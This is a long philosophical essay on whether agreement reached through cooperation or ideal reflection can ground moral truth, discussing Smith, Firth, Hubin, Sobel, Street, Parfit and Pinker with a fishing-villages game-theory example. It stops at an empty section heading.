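# Moral realism as convergence: can agreement reached through cooperation ground moral truth without God or cosmic moral facts?

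## What does it mean to rest morality on convergence?

Moral realists hold that moral claims state facts and that some of them are true. Many realists have looked for the source of those facts in God, or have held that moral facts are part of the universe in their own right, much as the facts of arithmetic seem to be. A smaller group of philosophers and scientists holds that moral truth lies in what creatures with different interests would come to agree on because cooperation leaves all of them better off. Coming to agree in this way is usually called "convergence", but the word covers several different things, and much of the argument over the view depends on which of them an author means.

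### What might make "slavery is wrong" true

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), sorts views of morality by two questions, whether moral claims purport to report facts and whether some of them are true. A realist answers yes to both. For a realist, "Slavery is wrong" is the same sort of claim as "Nyx is a black cat", true or false depending on how things are, and it is true. Sayre-McCord thinks the answers determine whether the objection to slavery is more than taste or local custom, and whether anyone can make sense of moral progress.

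Robust realists also hold that moral facts are irreducible, so that no psychological or economic description captures them, and that these facts do not depend on what anyone wants or would agree to. On their view, slavery would be wrong even if every human being, or every perfectly rational being, approved of it.

A divine command theorist holds that slavery is wrong because God forbids it. Sayre-McCord points out that a powerful being's command implies nothing about what anyone ought to do unless people owe that being obedience. In *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’*, the philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne (2024) offers a premise that would support such a duty: someone who uses a gift given on a condition ought to keep the condition. If there is a God, he argues, human life is a gift of that kind. Swinburne treats the premise as a fundamental moral principle in its own right, so God's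 will can settle many particular duties without being the source of morality as a whole.

Error theorists answer yes to Sayre-McCord's first question and no to his second. They agree that "slavery is wrong" purports to report a fact, but they deny that any such fact exists. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, compares them to atheists, who understand "God loves you" but think it untrue. Error theorists also think "slavery is morally permissible" is untrue, so their view does not support the slaveholder.

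Expressivists answer no to the first question because they think a person who calls slavery wrong is voicing an attitude. A. J. Ayer, an early defender of this kind of view, held that saying "stealing money is wrong" is much like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. On this view, "slavery is wrong" is strictly neither true nor false, though later writers such as Simon Blackburn have tried to show that expressivists can still call it true.

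Relativists do allow moral truths, but only relative to some person or group. For example, "slavery is wrong" might be true relative to an abolitionist's standards and false relative to a slaveholder's. The opposite of relativism is absolutism, the view that moral truths are not relative to anyone. Joyce warns against treating relativism as the opposite of objectivity, since someone could believe that different castes objectively have different duties. If different groups would converge on different moral views, a convergence theorist may end up a relativist without meaning to.

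### Whether a convergence view counts as realism

Joyce uses a diamond to show that there can be facts that depend on what people think and facts that don't. The diamond consists of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but it is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that. Joyce then separates two senses of realism. Minimal realism requires only Sayre-McCord's two conditions, that moral claims purport to state facts and that some of them are true. Robust realism, in Joyce's use of the term, also requires that moral facts be objective, as the diamond's composition is. A convergence theorist who thinks agreement makes moral claims true treats the wrongness of slavery as more like the diamond's price than its composition, though the agreement would have to be reached under rather demanding conditions.

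Many realists will not accept this view as realism, because they think moral facts must be stance-independent. In *Moral Stance-Independence*, Terence Cuneo counts certain attitudes and activities as stances, "whether actual or counterfactual", and calls a fact stance-independent if, roughly, a complete account of what it consists in mentions no stances. This requirement excludes majority opinion as the source of moral truth, a view hardly any philosopher would defend. Because it covers counterfactual stances, it also excludes the agreement that perfectly informed and rational people would reach if there were any. Constructivists, who hold that moral truths come from a suitably specified point of view, reject the requirement.

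Sayre-McCord, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that self-described realists disagree about whether moral realism allows moral facts to depend on people. Some think such dependence changes the subject, while others regard at least some constructivist views as serious candidates for a defence of realism. He also doubts that mind-independence is a good test, since it would seem to rule out realism about psychology, whose facts are all about minds.

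The line between objectivist and non-objectivist theories is hard to draw. Utilitarians make rightness depend on happiness, which is a mental state. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that moral properties are dispositions to draw a certain response from an "ideal observer", someone omniscient, disinterested and dispassionate. Firth called the theory objectivist, but Joyce classifies it as non-objectivist. Joyce also reports a more careful test from Elizabeth Tropman, on which a moral fact about an act is objective as long as it does not depend *only* on someone's attitudes to the act or beliefs about its moral status, whether that person is real or hypothetical. A theory probably fails this test if it says slavery is wrong simply because ideal agents would disapprove of it, but it may well pass if it bases the wrongness on what slavery does to people who have to live together. Convergence views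 therefore need not all fall on the same side of the line, and classifying them does not settle the harder question of whether agreement can make anything right.

### Ends, rules and verdicts

Imagine two villages that fish the same lake. People in the market village sell their catch in the city and want the money. People in the shrine village believe their ancestors rest in the lake and want it full of fish for their sake, though they also eat the fish. If both villages fish all year, the stock collapses and each catches 20 tonnes a year. If both stop fishing during the two spawning months, each catches 50. The arrangement is positive-sum, meaning both sides gain compared with not cooperating, and both villages accept the closed season.

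The two villages have converged on a rule but not on ends, because one still wants money and the other still wants to honour the dead.

A third thing people can agree on is the verdict in a particular case. Suppose a man nets spawning fish at night. Both villages condemn him, the market village as a cheat and the shrine village as a desecrator. Suppose instead that a widow takes three fish in the closed months to feed her children. The market village doesn't mind, since the loss of three fish does it no harm, but the shrine village is appalled. People can therefore reach the same verdict for different reasons, and they can share a rule but still disagree about a case.

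Different authors need different kinds of convergence. Michael Smith needs agreement on ends, since he argues that fully rational agents would converge in what they desire. David Gauthier and Steven Pinker need much less agreement, because they start from self-interested agents who keep wanting different things and ask which rules would benefit them all.

Swinburne starts from judgements about fairly narrow kinds of action. Following Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, he treats some of these as "moral fixed points", for instance that it is wrong to torture others just because they have inconvenienced you. He then uses what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, which means finding a simple principle that entails most of one's firm judgements and using it to correct the weaker ones. In one of Swinburne's examples, John thinks killing is permissible in a list of cases that includes duels over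 insults. Mary points out that a simpler principle covers most of the list: killing is wrong except as a court's retribution for a killing or to prevent further killing. This principle rules out duels, and John may well accept it. But if he is very strongly convinced that duels are justified, Swinburne allows that he can rationally keep the conviction and resist the principle. The method can therefore lead people from shared judgements to shared rules, but it doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

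Agreement on rules can break down when circumstances change, because people may support the same rule for different reasons. *Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) observes that people with very different worldviews all favour health and wealth, partly because these help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both vote for hospitals. If each had far more power to shape a life, the first would aim for undifferentiated bliss and the second for a life rich in fulfilled wishes. Agreement at the lake could fail in the same way. If the market village builds a fish farm and no longer needs the wild stock, it loses its reason for keeping the closed season, while the shrine village's reason is as strong as ever.

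The two sides might still strike a bargain. In the essay's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering. He starts to recycle, she stops littering, and both think the world has improved, though their values are no closer than before. One point of disagreement between convergence theorists and their critics is whether such a trade could ground moral truth.

### Convergence as evidence and convergence as ground

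Suppose ten jewellers test a diamond and all report that it is carbon. Their agreement is good evidence that the stone is carbon, but it doesn't make it carbon. Now suppose the jewellers and their customers agree to trade it at $1,000. That agreement more or less constitutes its price. Philosophers have used moral convergence in both ways, as evidence of moral truth and as what constitutes it, and the two are easy to confuse.

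In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Patrick Hassan cites several authors, including Smith, David Brink, Peter Singer and Michael Huemer, who treat convergence as evidence of moral truth. They infer from growing agreement over time, such as the rejection of slavery, that people were discovering something true. Bernard Williams had already doubted this inference. He thought that ethical opinion might converge, but that we could not explain this, as we can in science, by saying that inquiry had been "guided by how things actually are". Hassan adds that a community might settle on shared moral views for the sake of cohesion, much as a football team has to agree on one colour of kit, though it hardly matters which. If so, the agreement is poor evidence of moral facts that existed beforehand.

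For someone who thinks that convergence grounds moral truth, explaining convergence by self-interest need not count against moral truth. Nathan Cofnas argues that self-interest, together with the empathy it tends to foster in the long run, explains the spread of liberal values better than moral truth does. In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Marcus Arvan accepts that this defeats Huemer's argument as a case for one influential form of realism. But Arvan also defends enlightened self-interest realism, on which moral truths are truths about what serves an agent's own ends in the long run. If he is right, an explanation in terms of self-interest is also an explanation in terms of moral truth.

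This reply could easily prove too much, because agreement also comes from fear and force. Moorhouse and MacAskill recall that the Mormon Church gave up plural marriage in 1890, under intense pressure from the US federal government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If any agreement could ground a moral truth, then federal pressure helped to make polygamy wrong, which nobody in this debate wants to say. Anyone who grounds morality in convergence therefore has to specify the conditions under which agreement counts.

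For Swinburne, convergence determines whether everyone has been talking about the same thing, a role that fits neither use exactly. He defines moral goodness partly by what "ideal reflection" would show to be very probably true. Ideal reflection means many centuries of reflective equilibrium among communities that know one another's views. He expects it to produce one system, but concludes that if it produced several, there would be several senses of "morally good" and so of "moral realism".

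### The idealised and the reachable optimum

Theorists have specified the conditions in two main ways. The first is the idealised optimum, which is what agents would settle on if they were fully informed and fully rational. In the lake example, such villagers might agree on an annual quota in tonnes and reset it every year from an exact count of the fish. The second is the reachable optimum, the best set of rules that a society can get to from where it stands, by steps its members have reason to take. Real villagers cannot count the fish, and neither village trusts the other's account of its catch, but they can see from the shore whether a boat is out in the spawning months. They might try a closed week, find that catches improve, and extend it to a month and then to two. The closed season could then be their reachable optimum.

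Firth's ideal observer, Smith's fully rational agents and the hypothetical contractors whose choices fix the moral facts in Ronald Milo's theory all belong with the idealised optimum. Gauthier's bargainers are idealised too, though they keep their own interests. Pinker leans towards the reachable optimum, as do Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser, who tie moral facts to what sustains cooperation in actual societies. Peter Railton draws on both. He defines a person's good by what that person would want with full information, and he also describes social pressures that can push real societies towards better rules.

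The idealised version has trouble explaining why anyone should care how an ideal observer would react. Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that stealing a newspaper might draw disapproval from an ideal observer, cheers from drunken Vikings and contempt from medieval samurai. The theory has to explain why the first of these hypothetical reactions should matter to the thief and the others should not. One answer is that the observer is an improved version of the thief himself, whose opinion he has some reason to respect. But his improved self may disagree with somebody else's, which leads back to relativism.

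The reachable version does better on this point, since by definition the members of the society have reasons to take each step. But the rules a society can reach depend on where it starts. In a slaveholding society, the slaves have every reason to want slavery abolished, but the slaveholders may have reason to refuse each step toward abolition. If a step has to suit everyone, the best rules the society can reach might still allow slavery, and a convergence theorist would have to explain how "slavery is wrong" could already have been true there.

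## Would fully informed, rational agents want the same things?

On Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, "this act is right" means roughly that any ideal observer would approve of the act. The observer has six characteristics:

- omniscience about non-moral facts
- omnipercipience, the power to imagine all those facts as vividly as if they were present, including what an act would be like for each person it affects
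- disinterestedness, or having no stake in the outcome for any particular person
- dispassionateness, or freedom from emotions such as jealousy and personal affection
- consistency
- normality in all other respects

Firth limited the observer's omniscience to non-moral facts to avoid circularity. An observer who knew the moral facts would disapprove of theft because theft is wrong, so the disapproval could not be what makes theft wrong.

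The theory works only if ideal observers agree. If one would approve of a mercy killing and another would disapprove, they share no single reaction, and the theory can't settle whether the killing is right. Firth's conditions remove ignorance and favouritism, which makes disagreement less likely but doesn't rule it out. Firth also requires the observers to be otherwise "normal", and if that means normal for a human being, they might agree only because they share a human temperament.

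### Smith's argument

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), replaced the observer with a fully rational version of each agent. The problem in his title is that three plausible claims seem inconsistent: moral judgements are beliefs about objective matters, people who judge an act right are normally motivated to do it, and, as Hume held, beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. Smith proposed that a moral judgement is a belief about what one would desire if one were fully rational. Someone who holds this belief but has no desire to act on it is incoherent by her own standards, which is why the judgement normally motivates her.

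Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, went over the argument again thirty years later. It has five main steps:

1. A person has a reason to do something if her fully rational self would want her to do it.
2. Someone is fully rational if she has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Smith took these conditions from Bernard Williams and added that correct deliberation includes making one's desires into a coherent and unified set.
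3. Talk of reasons presupposes that all fully rational selves would agree. If they merely wanted whatever each happened to start out wanting, their desires would be arbitrary, and Smith thought arbitrary desires could not justify anything.
4. If all fully rational selves would agree, there are reasons that bind everyone. The moral ones concern such things as people's flourishing, or treating people with equal concern and respect.
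5. If they would not agree, there are no such reasons and no moral facts.

The fully rational self acts as an adviser, much as in Peter Railton's account of a person's good, and may recommend something it would not do itself. Smith imagines a man who wants only pleasure. His rational self would eat an apple rather than chocolate, because the apple brings more pleasure in the long run. But if the actual man could resist the chocolate only by hurting himself, and the pain were great enough, his rational self would want him to eat the chocolate.

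The agreement in step 3 has to hold among all possible rational beings. Suppose everyone alive, after perfect reflection, wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. Smith thinks their agreement would still be an accident. They might have wanted something else, and the moral facts would then have been different, which is the relativism he set out to avoid.

### Whether coherence can unite different desires

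Correcting false beliefs could bring people closer to wanting the same things. If the shrine village's beliefs about its ancestors are false, a fully informed villager would lose them, and perhaps the desire for a full lake too. But a villager who loves a full lake for its own sake has made no factual mistake.

In *Converging on values*, Hubin (1999) allows that facts can sometimes change even these basic desires. Someone who loves dangerous sports for their own sake may learn how much they frighten his family and decide to rid himself of the desire. But he decides this because he already cares more about his family than about the sports. Someone without that concern would learn the same fact and continue as before.

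Convergence must therefore come mostly from correct deliberation, which for Smith chiefly means making one's desires coherent. Hubin describes a case in which this works well. Two people each want their friends to flourish but have no such wish for strangers. When they try to unify their desires, they find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, so they come to want everyone to flourish. Smith relied on a similar process in which people's desires follow their beliefs about what is desirable. He thought these beliefs would converge as arguments improved and weak convictions dropped out, and that the desires would then converge too. He also appealed to moral agreements that people had already reached through argument.

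The result of this process depends on what people want to begin with. Hubin asks us to compare someone who wants others to flourish, for its own sake, with someone who wants others to suffer and die, also for its own sake. Given all the facts and as much time as they like to unify their desires, each can end up with a fully coherent set, but Hubin sees no reason to think the two sets would match. Perhaps no human being is quite like the second person, or perhaps any such person also has gentler desires that we could appeal to. In that case people would agree because of a lucky fact about human nature, but Smith needs the agreement to come from reason.

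Reflection might even make people disagree more. In another of Hubin's examples, one person wants a slightly more progressive income tax than another. As they learn the facts and work out what general aims best fit their views, one becomes a radical egalitarian and the other a believer in laissez-faire.

There may also be more than one correct way to tidy a single person's desires. Hubin calls one set of desires an "admissible successor" of another if an agent can get to it without rational error, only by dropping false beliefs, adding relevant true ones and deliberating correctly. His underdetermination thesis is that at least one set of desires has at least two admissible successors. An example he uses for a different purpose illustrates this. Suppose I want to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges but avoid blackberries and tangerines. I could tidy these desires by wanting all the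 berries and none of the citrus fruit, or by wanting all five fruits. Either way I change two of the five desires and get a simple pattern, and coherence alone doesn't favour one over the other.

If Hubin is right, Smith's argument already has a problem at step 1, because there may be no fact about what *my* fully rational self would want, let alone what everyone's would.

### What rational agents would have to agree on

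Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, attacks both of Smith's main claims: that reasons require agreement, and that we can be fairly confident of getting it. He first asks what the agreement would be about.

Smith needs each rational agent to want the same thing *for herself* in the same circumstances. Agreement about which reasons each person has would be easy to reach but would show very little. If everyone accepted that a person's reasons depend on her own desires, they could agree that a sadist has reason to be cruel and a nurse has reason to be kind. What agents agree on must also be specific enough to matter. Perhaps all rational agents want to live a good life, but they could still disagree about every moral question.

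Tastes look like a problem for convergence, since no amount of reflection will get everyone to prefer beer to wine. Smith responds by counting a person's tastes among her circumstances. I like beer, but I can agree that if I preferred wine, I would have reason to go to the wine bar. Sobel thinks this is a strength of Smith's view.

It works only for preferences that people are willing to treat as tastes. Sobel borrows Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is happy to eat it in any situation in which he likes it, so his dislike is a taste. He also opposes cruelty, and this is an ideal because he wants not to be cruel even in a situation in which he would enjoy it. For Smith's convergence to happen, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also share the ideals. At the lake, a shrine villager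 may want to honour the dead even if she someday stops caring about them. A market villager may regard honouring the dead as a matter of taste, and learning more about the fish would not settle their disagreement.

Some ideals are purely personal, too. One of Sobel's examples is a person who wants to dress fashionably no matter what, but doesn't think others would be immoral or irrational not to. Full convergence would have to eliminate even these ideals, so it requires far more than agreement about morality.

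Sobel also denies that reasons require agreement. Smith had argued that without agreement, people discussing reasons would talk past each other, each meaning "a reason for me". But two people can argue about whether a third, Anna, has a reason to leave her job. Both are asking what Anna would want if she deliberated properly, and there can be a fact about that, just as there is a fact about what red wine does to the body.

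The charge of arbitrariness seems weaker still. I like chocolate ice cream more than vanilla, and that is reason enough to choose it. Taken strictly, Smith's view implied that if rational agents failed to converge, nobody would have any reason even to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, and Smith no longer requires convergence for non-moral reasons. In his 2024 essay, he says that it is up to each of us to choose how to live, and that we can do so only because many of our desires are arbitrary.

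The demand is more plausible when applied to moral reasons. Most people think a torturer has a reason to stop even if he enjoys torture.

### The ideally coherent Caligula

Sharon Street defends the possibility of such a torturer in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Her ideally coherent Caligula, borrowed from Gibbard, delights in torturing people. He knows all the non-moral facts, makes no mistakes in reasoning, and has perfectly consistent values. On reflection, he finds nothing in his own outlook that counts against his love of torture. Street's other eccentrics include a man devoted to counting blades of grass. The title refers to a man Derek Parfit imagined, who cares about his pain in the ordinary way except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday.

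The blog post *Objectivity and Truth* (2010) sets out three reactions to Caligula. Followers of Kant deny that he is possible, because they think practical reasoning itself commits every agent to moral values. Realists typically think he is possible but would be wrong to act on his values. Humeans such as Street think he is possible and could have a reason to torture. In her view, what matters to an agent depends on the values the agent happens to start with. She can still say that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him.

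Smith's 1994 argument is more vulnerable than any of these views. It requires agreement among all possible rational agents, so a single possible rational Caligula would defeat it, and then there would be no moral facts. It doesn't matter that nobody like him has ever lived, because, as Sobel puts it, we could not make ourselves right by killing dissenters.

To show that Street's Caligula is impossible, someone has to find a contradiction in his values, and their cruelty alone isn't one. It isn't enough that a whole life of perfectly consistent cruelty is much harder to picture than to describe in a few lines, or that a real tyrant would probably have friends, fears and regrets that pull the other way.

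Caligula might still accept a rule against torture if he lived among people strong enough to torture him. He would then converge with them on a rule but keep his own ends, which is much less convergence than Smith wanted.

### Smith's second attempt

Smith now accepts that his original argument for convergence failed. He explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both reason very well, and each considers the other's premises and finds grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. At least one of them must have started from bad premises, but Smith cannot say which without knowing what is really desirable, and on his theory that depends on what ideal reasoners would agree to want. In 1994 he had blamed failures to agree on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits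 that he could not identify either without assuming what is desirable.

Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have their own standards. A good parasite, for instance, feeds successfully off its host. Agents form beliefs and act to satisfy their desires, and Smith thinks they too can be better or worse at what they do. The best agents *robustly* do what they have most reason to do, which means they would still act on their strongest reasons if circumstances changed.

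A Humean ideal agent has coherent desires, complete knowledge of means and perfect self-control, but he could still fail in two ways. His desires today may lead him to damage his own ability to act later, and other people may get in his way. A Humean can say that in the ideal case the agent's desires happen to fit with everyone else's, or that he is strong enough to dominate the others or lives out of their reach. But each of these is a matter of luck, and the agent's success would be fragile.

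Smith therefore gives every ideal agent two further desires. One is for all agents to have the capacities they need to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities, as long as that use doesn't interfere with others. Ideal agents also live among other ideal agents. The two desires are part of what makes an agent ideal, so all possible ideal agents share them. The resulting reasons are categorical, which means they bind an agent whatever that agent wants. Beyond this, ideal agents can want anything. By this standard, Caligula is not an ideal agent, even if he is perfectly coherent.

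I doubt this would move Caligula. Other people's desire not to interfere protects his projects from them. His own desire not to interfere would protect his future self, which he may well care about, but otherwise it mostly protects other people. He could agree with everything Smith says about the fragility of agency and conclude that everybody else should show restraint. Smith has to answer that agents are ideal only as members of a community of ideal agents, and a Humean will want to see that step defended. Smith postpones arguing that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

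Even if Smith's argument succeeds, it shows only that everyone has reason to help, not to interfere, and otherwise to do as they please, and he admits that the content and weight of these reasons are very vague. More philosophy might make them somewhat more precise, but he thinks people will have to settle the rest by agreeing on social rules. Part of morality as we know it would then depend on agreements that actual people reach.

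### Parfit on agreement in ideal conditions

Parfit was a robust realist, so he needed agreement as evidence that people can recognise moral truths, not to make moral claims true. In *On What Matters* (2011) he claimed that people would come to have similar normative beliefs if they all knew the relevant non-normative facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. His claim was about beliefs, whereas Smith's was about desires, so a Caligula who believed that torture was wrong but still wanted to do it would not be a counterexample to Parfit's.

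Parfit supported the claim partly by explaining away actual disagreements, for example as due to ignorance, self-interest or religious teaching. He also tried to show that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist moral theories agree (Baumann 2018, *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*), although many philosophers had thought these three families were deeply opposed. Baumann raises the problem of underdetermination: theories that agree about which acts are wrong may still disagree about what makes them wrong. I also think agreement among these three would tell us little about Caligula, because all of them begin with some concern for other people.

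"Distorting influences", like "group-think", must be defined independently of the conclusions people reach. If we count someone's thinking as distorted only because he reaches the wrong conclusion, the claim that undistorted people agree is true by definition.

Street raised a different objection to Parfit. According to Chappell's *Knowing What Matters*, Street argues that if moral facts do not cause our beliefs, and many conflicting moral outlooks are perfectly coherent, it would be a "striking coincidence" if ours were anywhere near correct. She compares this to a lottery in which, if there is an independent moral truth, we are probably among the losers, along with Caligula and the grass-counter. The blog post *Moral Lottery* (2011) objects that the comparison assumes what it needs to show. We give each lottery ticket the same chance because we know how the draw works, but nothing similar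 requires us to give Caligula's values the same chance of being true as our own.

I think this reply is fair, but it won't help anyone who thinks convergence *makes* moral claims true. Parfit can say that Caligula is wrong because, unlike Smith, he doesn't think moral truth depends on Caligula's agreement.

Parfit also held that merely possible disagreement in ideal conditions would challenge our beliefs much less than deep actual disagreement. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) objects that he gives no argument for this, and asks what evidence a view's actual advocates add. They might tell us something if we were unsure whether careful thinkers could hold the view. But once we grant that an ideal reasoner could be a Caligula, it is hard to see what we would learn from meeting one.

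### What it would take to be fully informed

All of this assumes that the idea of a fully informed agent makes sense. Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that it does. They were criticising theories of what is good for a person, but Sobel notes in his later article that those theories are remarkably similar to Williams's and Smith's account of reasons.

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to become a nun or a trader. She can read about both lives, but she can't learn from reading what it is like to live them. A fully informed person, it seems, would know what both are like. But Ruth can't have both experiences at once, because nobody can combine a nun's untroubled faith with a trader's confident unbelief.

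If she lived the two lives one after the other, the first would change how she experienced the second. A nun who has spent ten years on a trading floor knows what she gave up, so her life in the convent differs from that of a woman who entered at eighteen. The order may also change what she ends up wanting, since she might find trading shallow after the convent, or the convent dull after trading. If we wiped her memory after each life and restored all the memories at the end, she would again have to hold incompatible outlooks in mind together. Firth's omnipercipient observer has the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

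Rosati also argues that what people take from an experience depends on their character. A timid person and a bold one will learn different things from a year at sea. To appreciate every possible life, Ruth's ideal self might need a temperament very unlike her own, and it would then be unclear why Ruth should take its advice.

Full information causes problems even when the facts are simple. Frank Jackson, writing in the same journal issue as Smith, describes a doctor choosing between three drugs for a patient. Drug B will very probably give him a partial cure. One of drugs A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. In fact, A is the cure. A fully informed adviser would seem to want her to give A, but Jackson thinks she morally ought to give B, because it would be wrong to gamble with the patient's life. Smith distinguishes the reasons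 the facts give her from the reasons the evidence gives her, and she should give B according to the evidence. Jackson thinks this kind of answer avoids the question of what she really ought to do.

Anyone who specifies ideal conditions has to decide such details as how long people reflect, whom they talk to, which arguments they hear first and which moods count as distortions. Small changes in any of these might lead the same person to a different conclusion. If people reached the same conclusions under every reasonable version of the conditions, the details would not matter and the agreement would be impressive. Otherwise, whoever chose the conditions would partly determine the resulting morality.

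In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The AI would act on these idealised wishes only where they agreed. The proposal concerns actual human beings, so it excludes the wishes of a merely possible Caligula. It doesn't assume that people would agree about everything, but the AI would have little to do if they agreed about very few things.

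## Can mutual advantage give self-interested agents moral rules?

Caligula is less of a problem for theorists who need people to share only rules, not ends. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short, popular argument of this kind in *The Moral Instinct* (2008), an essay for the New York Times. The philosopher David Gauthier had already given a much more rigorous one in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

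### Pinker's if-thens

Pinker's essay is mostly about the psychology of moral feeling, but near the end he asks whether morality is anything more. Perhaps the difference between right and wrong depends on our nervous system, as the difference between red and green does. He doesn't think God can ground morality. If God has no reasons for his commands, Pinker sees no reason to take them seriously, and if God has reasons, we can appeal to those directly. A realm of moral truths like those of mathematics is, he says, "too rich for many philosophers' blood". He settles for a "diluted version" of realism, which replaces "cosmically inscribed Thou-Shalts" with "at least a few If-Thens".

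The if-thens apply to any rational agent who wants to survive and lives among others. Pinker thinks two features of reality push such an agent towards morality.

One of Pinker's points is that many interactions are positive-sum. Two neighbours are both better off if they share their surpluses, rescue each other's children and don't shoot at each other. Pinker admits that each might do slightly better still by being selfish while the other cooperates. But this is true of both neighbours, and if both are selfish, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He regards these facts as part of "the nature of things", and they would hold whatever our brains were like.

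The other is the interchangeability of perspectives. Suppose Ann asks Ben to get off her foot. If she wants him to take her seriously, she can't say that her interests count and his don't just because she is Ann, since Ben could say the same about himself. Pinker finds this idea in the Golden Rule, in Kant, and in Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be.

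Pinker returned to the argument in *Why It Is Rational To Be Good*, Persuasion's extract from his 2021 book *Rationality*. Hume had said it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Pinker grants this but notes that, for Hume, it was no more irrational to prefer pain and poverty for oneself. He then assumes that people want good things to happen to them and that they live with others who can help or hurt them. He thinks both assumptions hold for any real reasoner, because creatures with fragile bodies would not have survived long enough to reason if they had cared nothing for themselves or had lived alone. Once such creatures start making demands on one another, impartiality follows, because what words like "I" and "mine" refer to depends on who is speaking.

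### The exchange with Shaw

In early 2016 the philosopher Tamsin Shaw reviewed five books by psychologists, including one of Pinker's, alongside two reports on the CIA's torture of detainees. She argued that these psychologists judged moral beliefs by how well the beliefs served social cooperation. She doubted that such a minimal norm could give their profession a reliable moral compass, since some of its members had helped the military with interrogations.

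Pinker and another of the psychologists, Jonathan Haidt, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books (2016) that none of the five books used cooperation as the test of what is truly moral. In biology, "cooperation" is a technical term for organisms acting together for mutual benefit, and the concept helps explain how feelings such as trust and guilt evolved. They added that Shaw herself had noticed Pinker's appeal to interchangeable perspectives. She called it "oddly restrictive", which they thought an odd description of an idea shared by Kant, Spinoza and the world's major religions.

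Shaw replied that people had overcome their callousness towards slaves and their revulsion at racial mixing through moral deliberation, without help from brain scans, and that we can work out which gut feelings to trust only by moral reasoning. She didn't return to interchangeability.

Pinker had good reason to deny that cooperation is the test of morality. The psychologists who advised on interrogation were cooperating with the military, presumably to the benefit of both, and the detainees suffered for it. But in 2008 he had offered positive-sum games as one of two benchmarks for "morality itself". If we can't tell from mutual benefit which cooperation is moral, we have to rely on the other benchmark, interchangeability.

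### An egoist with nothing to justify

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, saw that an egoist could escape this kind of argument by claiming only that each person should pursue their own good. This principle gives no one special treatment, so Ann and Ben can both assert it without contradiction. Pinker's point about pronouns is still a good reply to egoists who say that their own happiness matters more than anyone else's from every point of view, because they have to explain what makes them special.

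The careful egoist can even tell other people what they ought to do. A chess player may think that her opponent ought to try to win, and still hope that he loses.

Pinker might answer that nobody will help an egoist who talks like this, but people can get help in other ways. The market village can tell the shrine village, "We'll stay off the lake in the spawning months if you do." This offer makes no claim about whose interests count. A village with enough boats could make a threat instead. The argument from interchangeability therefore binds only people who want to justify themselves to others.

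Most of us do want to, and someone who gave it up would have a strange and probably lonely life. But Pinker's wording makes the moral obligation depend on this desire. Ann must treat Ben's interests like her own if she wants him to take her seriously, and unless she is "Galactic Overlord". A reader who commented on the extract in Persuasion drew the uncomfortable conclusion that the more power people have, the less moral they need to be in order to be rational.

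People can also choose whom to justify themselves to. Two villages might treat each other fairly and still agree to drive a third off the lake, especially if the third is too weak to bargain.

Pinker also argues on practical grounds that impartiality makes everyone, "on average", better off, because we can often help others a lot while giving up little ourselves. But some people can lose even when people gain on average. For example, a strong swimmer might rescue others and never need rescuing himself. He may well have good reasons to keep rescuing people, but his own advantage may not be one of them.

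### Why a good rule can fail

Even when a rule would benefit everyone, each person may do better by breaking it. Game theorists study this problem through the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other.

The lake can fit the same pattern. Suppose each village must decide whether to keep the closed season and can't see what the other does until spring is over. The numbers in the table measure how good each outcome is for each village, with the market village's score first.

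| | Shrine village keeps the season | Shrine village fishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Market village keeps the season** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Market village fishes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the shrine village keeps the season, the market village gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by fishing. If the shrine village fishes, the market village gets 0 by keeping the season and 1 by fishing. The market village does better by fishing in both cases, and so does the shrine village. Both therefore fish and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had kept the season.

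This outcome is an equilibrium, since neither village gains by changing its behaviour alone. If both villages keep the season, each could go from 3 to 5 by cheating, so keeping it together is not an equilibrium. Pinker is right that the villagers, if they talked it over, would agree that mutual restraint is the state to aim for, but they could agree on this and still both cheat.

Some theorists think people can get out of the dilemma by asking what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Both villages would then compare 3 with 1, ignore the other two outcomes, and keep the season. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, describes several versions of this reasoning. In Douglas Hofstadter's version, two people in identical positions should expect to reason their way to the same choice, so each should make the choice that is best if both make it. Critics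 such as Jon Elster call this magical thinking, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Istrate replies that people do reason this way. That may help explain why they cooperate, but it doesn't show an egoist why he should.

### Meeting again

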